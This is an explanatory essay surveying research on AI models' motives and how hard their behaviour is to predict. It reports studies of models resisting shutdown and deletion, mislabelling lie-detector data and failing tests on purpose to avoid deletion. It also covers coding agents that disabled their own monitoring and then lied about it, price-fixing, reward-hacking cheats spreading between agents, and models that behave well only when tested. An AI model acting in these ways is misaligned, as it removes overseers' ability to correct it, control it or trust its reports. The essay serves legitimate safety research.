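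Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

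Other results fit the idea that models learn motives from people. GPT-4o's discount rate fell as the delay grew longer, a pattern common in humans. The model has no lifespan or children that would explain this, but it was trained on a great deal of writing by people who have them. Larger models also had values that were more alike, and the researchers think this is because their training data overlap.

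But an agent can rank outcomes consistently without working to bring about the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first replicated the earlier result. Rankings fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to compete by writing essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked either high or low. Other language models, which weren't told about the prizes, judged which piece was better.

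| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked highly, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, against none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since a simple appeal improved their work, and they didn't ignore the prizes, because harmful ones made it worse. They may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, but the harmful prizes were equally imaginary. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that a model will act on its preferences in other contexts. If desire requires a disposition to act, as many philosophers think, a ranking alone may not count as a desire.

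Models' choices in decisions with consequences seem to be a better guide to their behaviour than their stated preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and the preferences inferred from these choices described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. However, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites other work in which preferences inferred from behaviour were only moderately coherent. The neat rankings in *Utility Engineering* may therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked their questions.

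### Why some models resist shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of the shutdown experiment with maths problems described earlier. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. But Thorstad suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well be evidence against widespread resistance. Small changes in wording also had large effects.

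In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who ran the replacement test mentioned earlier, looked for the cause of the behaviour. They ran a similar test on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each of five conditions. They counted the model as complying only if it accepted the shutdown at once, so trying to save its work first counted as a failure.

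| What the model faced | Accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with no warning beforehand | 7% |
| A warning beforehand, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, adding that this comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, adding that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is complete | 100% |

When the model failed to comply despite a warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. A strong drive to survive should have appeared when the model expected to be wiped and replaced, but it didn't. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. The same instructions also worked on two OpenAI models. However, the model often suspected that the shutdown was part of a puzzle, so the experiment may reveal little about how it would respond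 to a threat it believed.

Schlatter's team had also told models that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, but some models still resisted. Google DeepMind tested that team's wording and found it less effective than its own. But both groups agree that the models were mostly trying to complete their task.

A critic objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, a model's compliance with clear instructions shows only that it currently prioritizes them over the task. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation. The researcher is right about what the experiment measured, but the critic is right that reasoning about a particular task could become dangerous by itself, because almost any long task gives an agent a reason to avoid interruption.

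More recent tests suggest that unfinished work is only part of the explanation. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the AI to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting deletion or reporting its own error. The models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of 6,944 trials, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the trials where a model acted this way, what the person needed never happened.

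The researchers varied the scenarios to find out why the models resisted. When they replaced permanent deletion with a restriction, the share of trials in which a model resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When they made the work less likely to fail without the model, resistance citing the task halved and resistance citing the model's own fate did not change. If both reasons were excuses for the same motive, we wouldn't expect these changes to affect them so differently.

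Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that called for the same decision but differed in who or what it affected.

| What the agent did | In one version | In the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data for training a lie detector | 21% if the detector would monitor the agent | 7% if it would monitor another agent or a person |
| Deliberately failed a test | 24% if a high score meant deletion | 5% if the score had no such consequence |
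| Resisted deleting itself and its memory | 10% if only its own memory was at stake | 54% if the memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes |
| Resisted a cost cut | 51% if it would remove the agent | 64% if it would remove an ordinary tool |

In the first two comparisons, the agents seem to have acted partly because the outcome affected them. The other two show that an agent concerned about someone's records or tools could easily be mistaken for one that wants to survive. One system can have both kinds of motive. So Drexler's argument that training doesn't score a system on its survival doesn't rule out self-protection. A model might still learn it from human characters or as a means to finishing its work.

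The study is limited because one language model played all the people, who said nothing more after handing over the decision, and most models tried each scenario only twice. Some of the behaviour may also be less worrying than it sounds. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of trials, but in 43% of those it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but in real life it would often be sensible.

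Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way people protect those they care about, which would fit the persona selection model. They also suggest that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity between AI systems. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

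### Is over-persistence a motive?

In October 2026, OpenAI described two internal incidents in which coding agents weakened the systems monitoring them. Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (2026) that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do this. One agent later gave a false answer about what it had done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) also describes the reason as unknown.

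Whether over-persistence is a motive depends partly on what "motive" covers. An agent might want only to complete its task but misjudge what its instructions allow. Its persistence would then come from an ordinary goal and a mistake about permission, and a clear correction should be enough to stop it. If an agent instead pushed past obstacles on any task, even when stopping would serve the user better, its persistence would be a drive in the sense used here.

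Each account of where motives come from could explain a drive to finish tasks. Reinforcement learning strengthens persistence whenever persisting helps agents complete more tasks. A model might also be playing an overzealous employee, a familiar character in human writing. And companies that want their agents to finish jobs will tend to keep the models that give up least often.

Marks and colleagues describe a related case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit. It agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The goal came from the instructions, so the behaviour can be explained without a standing drive. Still, the model seems to have given honesty much less weight than profit.

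We can't tell from OpenAI's two incidents which explanation is right. The false denial looks like an attempt to hide something, which mere enthusiasm for the task wouldn't explain. But the agent may instead have misremembered what it had done or given the answer it thought the user expected.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the cancellation test, suggested earlier, on many unrelated tasks. An agent that had only misunderstood its permissions should stop every time. If an agent kept working on cancelled tasks and removing obstacles to them, calling its persistence a motive would help us predict what it did next.

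## Why behaviour from unfamiliar motives is hard to predict

Researchers need tests like that one because the way people usually predict each other works badly on agents unlike themselves. People imagine being in the other person's place and ask what they would do. A shopkeeper who wonders whether a new assistant will take money from the till, for example, can imagine being alone in the shop a week before payday. The shopkeeper is then imagining the assistant's situation with the shopkeeper's own motives, which does little harm as long as the assistant has similar motives.

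### Imagining ourselves in their place

When we predict an agent's behaviour from our own motives and its motives differ, we get no sign that the prediction is wrong. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never asked why a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. They found her attractive themselves, and treated this as a fact about her that any observer would notice.

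Bostrom thinks an AI system could be much less like us than an alien would be. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and predators, and a social one might care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. We underestimate how much minds can differ because we have only compared people with each other. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains had the same structure and the same types of cell.

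Suppose an AI system controls a warehouse door, and a burglar wants it to open the door at night. Someone who imagines being the guard will worry about bribes and threats. The system may have no use for money and no fear of violence, but it might open the door at once for a caller who says an urgent delivery is late.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Even when we know an agent's goal, we can't foresee its actions if it plans much better than we do. Anyone who could predict every move of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov could play as well as he does by making the same moves. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a weak player can still predict that Kasparov will win.

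In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, the friend could make any of 59,049 sequences of turns. The visitor has no idea which one to expect but is confident of arriving. That confidence depends on believing that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

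If the visitor is wrong about what the friend wants, the friend's skill makes the prediction worse. A friend who secretly hoped the visitor would stay another night could use the same knowledge of the city to choose a route with a traffic jam that would seem accidental. The more capable an agent is, the more our predictions depend on correctly identifying its goal.

Predicting the result of an agent's actions may not be enough, because the method can matter. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to shorten its waiting list. Someone could correctly predict that the list will get shorter without knowing whether the agent will find more appointments or remove every patient who fails to answer an email, and the hospital will care which it does.

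We can sometimes get round this difficulty by limiting what the agent can affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, considers agents whose possible strategies we can't all imagine. A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't tip the board over. An agent with internet access and a budget is much harder to contain in this way.

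### Opposite motives behind the same actions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't work out an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, however much of that behaviour we observe. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which here means what the agent values and not a training signal, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the actions, *p*(*R*), and has to guess both *R* and *p*.

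Take a commuter who buys tea every morning and never coffee. At least three descriptions fit.

| Description | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the commuter chooses | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Tea |
| Does the opposite of what serves them, with reward −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Tea |
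| Fixed habit, no reward | 0 | 0 | Buys tea whatever the values are | Tea |

Watching the commuter in other shops wouldn't help us identify their motives. If we reverse every value and also reverse how the planner responds to those values, the two changes cancel and every choice stays the same. The habit can also explain the choices in any number of situations, because it is simply a list of what the commuter does in each.

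When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning the rational commuter's description into the perverse one's takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. All three descriptions in the table are close to the simplest possible.

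Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the description we would normally accept of a real person is probably more complicated than the alternatives, because it has to include the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to state the size of every such effect. How simple a description is also depends on the programming language it is written in. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, preferring simpler descriptions leads us away from the one we want.

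People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, such as what counts as a reasonable choice. When a friend burns the toast, we assume they wanted toast and made a mistake. Assumptions like this work because our friends resemble us, so we have less reason to trust such assumptions when an agent is unfamiliar.

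All three commuters will buy tea tomorrow, so an observer can predict that purchase without knowing their motives. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Motives matter for prediction when someone changes the agent. If an adviser corrected the commuters' mistakes, the rational one would go on buying tea and the perverse one would switch to coffee. Developers regularly improve the planning of AI systems, so they need to know which of a system's actions serve its goals and which are errors.

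A milder form of the problem is realistic, even if perversely irrational agents are not. Suppose an AI system passes 60% of a set of hacking tests. It may have tried its best, or it may have held back when it could have passed 90%. Both explanations fit the score, but we should expect a sudden improvement only if the system held back and later has a reason to try.

### The coin at the end of the level

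Observers see an agent in only some situations, so they have to consider motives that fit its behaviour so far but would lead it to act differently in future. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration in modern reinforcement learning of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

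In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall, and the agent was rewarded only for collecting it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

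The agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chose the agent's actions had learned to move right.

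In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were more keys than chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, much as the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested was drawn to a key it didn't need.

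A success rate can hide this kind of failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and compared the trained agent with a very simple policy that kept moving right and jumped at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| New method, pursuing both possible goals | 65.4% |
| New method, after a person chose between the goals | 71.7% |

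The agent mostly ran into coins by accident, though someone who saw only the figure of 59.1% might think it wanted the coin and was rather bad at getting it. The new method used pictures from 50 of the changed levels, without any information about reward, to work out two goals that would each explain the training. A person then looked at two pictures and picked the one that showed success. This single choice was very useful, but only because one of the two goals was the right one.

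More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Varied training helped less in a maze game, where a simulated mouse had to find cheese near one corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

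*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that concentrates training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. When agents in these experiments failed at the intended goal, they still did well on a substitute goal that nobody had used in training, so they had learned to do the wrong thing competently.

The coin experiment is several years old and used small networks. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) describes a more recent counterpart, with agents that can see a measure of their own success, such as a balance or a score. Reinforcement learning could make an agent chase the displayed payoff in areas it hadn't trained on, even at the expense of its real task.

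The CoinRun agent may have had no goal, only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal and if it were following rules without one. In a simple grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading competently for the wrong square had a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck. The test seems to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it does so by assuming that agents with goals pursue them fairly well. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in more complicated settings.

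### Motives that depend on company

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. Agents were told not to tailor their programs to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. They could either report the fault or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

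Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The figures below come from different experiments, so the comparisons are rough.

| What the agent saw besides its task | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A working cheat from an unnamed source | 20% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

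Other models also responded to their peers' cheating, though to different degrees. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 86% cheated when they could see one accepted cheat, compared with 9% otherwise. The effect on gpt-5.6-terra was smaller, with 58% cheating instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude's result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

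Seeing the cheat might have changed what the agents believed or what they wanted. An agent that wants to do whatever its operators accept would cheat once it concluded that they accept cheating, even though its motives hadn't changed. The 44% figure supports this, because those agents had seen no cheat. But permission can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats cheated anyway. Those agents may already have wanted to pass the test but lacked a way to do it.

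The change sometimes lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, where they couldn't see any teammates' work. 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

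When nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. So the order of events mattered as well as their content, and someone who knew only how the model behaved on its own would have predicted almost none of this.

All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The spread of bad behaviour is harder to measure outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that exchanged exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted badly behaved agents more than it made agents behave badly.

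Vaid's agents often wrote that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted before, but written reasoning can leave out the real causes. People who oversee AI agents now commonly use another model to review the agents' actions, written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

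### What we can still predict

Despite these difficulties, Bostrom thinks that we can predict AI behaviour to some extent. He suggests that we can predict a very intelligent system's motives from its design, from what it inherits from human minds, or from the reasons that agents with many different goals share.

Someone trying to predict an agent's behaviour could start with its design. If the developers succeeded in giving the agent the goal of keeping medicines in stock at a reasonable cost, it should reorder insulin before the shelves are empty. This kind of prediction is more reliable for a more intelligent agent, because it will be better at achieving what its designers intended. But knowing what the developers rewarded isn't enough, because an agent can learn a different goal even when the reward is exactly right, as happened in CoinRun.

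An agent's design can also stop describing it accurately once it is running. Bostrom notes that an agent might discard part of its goals if keeping that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent that could edit itself might drop its instructions for a flood if floods were very rare. The managers would still predict its behaviour correctly until a flood came.

The best reason to expect an artificial mind to resemble ours is that it may inherit something from people. Bostrom considered a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain, which might keep that person's motives, though he warned that copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Language models inherit from people more loosely, through the characters they learn from human writing. If the ordering agent is based on a language model, the managers might reasonably expect it to apologise for mistakes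 or to favour a supplier who has been polite.

It is uncertain how much knowledge of human behaviour helps in predicting a model's. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five models chose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either stuck to a single solution or did surprisingly badly. But copies of the same model behaved much alike, so observing one copy may help predict another more than observing one person helps predict another person, provided that both copies are in similar situations.

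We can make some predictions from reasons that many agents share, even if we know almost nothing about an agent's final goal. Whatever the ordering agent wants in the long run, it will probably find a larger budget and wider permissions useful. Bostrom thinks this approach works better as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to recognise such reasons. The approach is limited for agents with short tasks or modest aims, as described earlier, and the managers can't use it to predict whether the ordering agent will spend a larger budget on insulin.

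Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help where behaviour is ambiguous. If researchers found separate parts of a network that represented a goal and planned for it, they could change the goal and see whether the plans changed to match. This test would distinguish the rational commuter from the one with a fixed habit. However, a signal that researchers can read may not control what the agent does. In CoinRun, anyone who relied on the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

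In a small example from Vaid's study, a probe inside the open model Llama-3.1-8B measured how far the model treated cheating as permitted, on a scale from 0 when it worked alone to 1 when the instructions allowed cheating. A cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The permission explanation predicts this difference, but the margins of error overlap, and measuring the signal doesn't show that it caused the cheating.

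The managers can also test the agent in many different conditions without a theory of its motives. The rarer the situations in which different motives would lead to different behaviour, the more tests they need. If the agent would do something harmful in one situation in a thousand, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 74% chance of missing it, while 3,000 have about a 5% chance. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the agent can't recognise them, since an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests.

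Variety also has to be of the right kind. Armstrong and colleagues trained their standard agent on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one, so the agent could succeed without learning what the coin was for. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. The managers could follow this advice by showing the ordering agent a record in which another agent faked a delivery to meet its target and the system approved it.

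Testers can vary only the conditions they think of, and those depend on which motives they suspect. If people testing the system at the warehouse door think of it as a human guard, they will offer it money and threaten it, but may never tell it that a delivery is late.
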